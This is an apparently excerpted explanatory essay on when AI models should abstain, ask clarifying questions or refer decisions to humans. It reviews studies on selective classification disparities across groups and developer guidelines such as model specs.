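Much of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests this method on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. None of the datasets concerns values, and many of the "groups" are not populations. One group consists of patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube. A model may miss the fluid in these patients because it has learned to associate fluid with the tube.

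Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the worst-served group less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photos of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

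Abstention can lower accuracy because it removes the least confident answers, which aren't always the wrong ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 cases right for some group, and 25 of its 40 least confident answers are correct, abstaining on those 40 leaves only 25 correct answers out of 60, or 42%. In the study, models made unusually many confident mistakes on the groups where they did worst. Likewise, an assistant that is confidently wrong about a community's values would fail to ask the people who most need to be asked, even if it followed the value-of-information rule.

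As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, and abstention then raised accuracy for all the groups. This training requires each example to be labeled by group, and for little-documented groups it would also require examples that may not exist.

Later work has also looked at the opposite harm, in which a model abstains too often for some people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Abstention rates don't always differ between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers abstained at similar rates across genders (19% to 22% of cases), but more often for older pupils (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%). In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared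 ways of measuring confidence in models that label images, and found that the choice of measure affects this imbalance differently depending on the dataset.

An AI should ask or abstain more often about a group's values when it has worse information about that group, so developers shouldn't require equal abstention rates across groups. Sahoo and colleagues show that these rates are equal at every threshold only if confidence is statistically independent of group membership. A model that met this condition couldn't be less confident about an unsurveyed minority than about Americans. The unfairness lies in the lack of data and in what happens after the model abstains, so developers should check both how often each group gets an answer and how often that answer is wrong.

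*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a model abstain only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction for a subgroup, so that small subgroups aren't penalised for their size. This rule would suit a community known to be divided, such as group A, but it seems less suitable for a community with little data. Three matching answers from an unstudied community would probably not rule out the prediction that everyone agrees, so the model would go ahead where it should be most careful.

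### Acting without an answer

Often nobody is available to ask, or asking would be too much of a burden. An assistant can then choose an action that it can easily correct. For instance, it can send the cautious message and offer more detail. If every user who accepts frankness takes up the offer, the average result at 70%, after subtracting 1 for the extra message, is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, better than the 6.2 from asking first. If only half of them do, the average is 5.75, still better than the cautious message alone. Sending the frank message first doesn't work, because an apology can't undo it once a user's mother-in-law has read it.

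Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this idea on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer total clarifications (questions plus corrections) than the other methods. But the simulated users always spoke up when an answer missed their meaning. A woman offended by a message may stop writing, and the assistant would take her silence for approval.

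A cautious default is rarely neutral, and wording that seems neutral to a developer may just follow the norms of the developer's own country. At 70%, being cautious with everyone loses an average of 4.2 compared with knowing what each community accepts, and most of the people who lose would have preferred plain advice. Cautious wording must also still include the necessary health advice. Myna Bolo's tactful reply mentioned a pregnancy test, and a default that left it out would have protected the woman's modesty but put her health at risk.

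When a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and neither the user nor any survey can settle the question, the assistant should refer the decision to a person. Jones and colleagues report that abstention in medicine and criminal justice normally means handing uncertain cases to human experts. For small communities, a suitable expert may be hard to find. A doctor from the majority population may know no more about the community's norms than the model does, while a health worker from the community may know the user's family, so users should have a say in who receives their case. Referral also takes time, so an assistant should give urgent safety advice first and refer only the part that depends on values.

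### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out how the company's models should behave until the company replaced it in October 2026. It told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It also called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Both instructions fit the value-of-information rule, but "as appropriate" left the model to decide when to ask.

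OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which organises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Under the update, models should also be truthful about their uncertainty and follow relevant social norms by default. Context can make some questions unnecessary, since a user's wording may show how frank she wants to be. The default on social norms is harder to apply to a little-documented group, because a model that doesn't know the group's norms may fall back on a stereotype unless it also recognises that it should ask.

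Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves even more to the model's discretion, generally favouring good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. This makes sense for asking, because no fixed rule could cover every mix of stakes, drawbacks and doubts. But a model can't judge well when to ask if it underestimates its uncertainty, and telling it to use judgement won't correct an unjustified 95% confidence estimate. For groups with little data, developers could add a firmer instruction, such as never to take an irreversible action based only on the model's own guess about what the group values.

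Worked examples in the guidelines could also help if they cover hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the examples added in the newer version have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would show how to reply to a woman with a late period who comes from a community the model has read almost nothing about.
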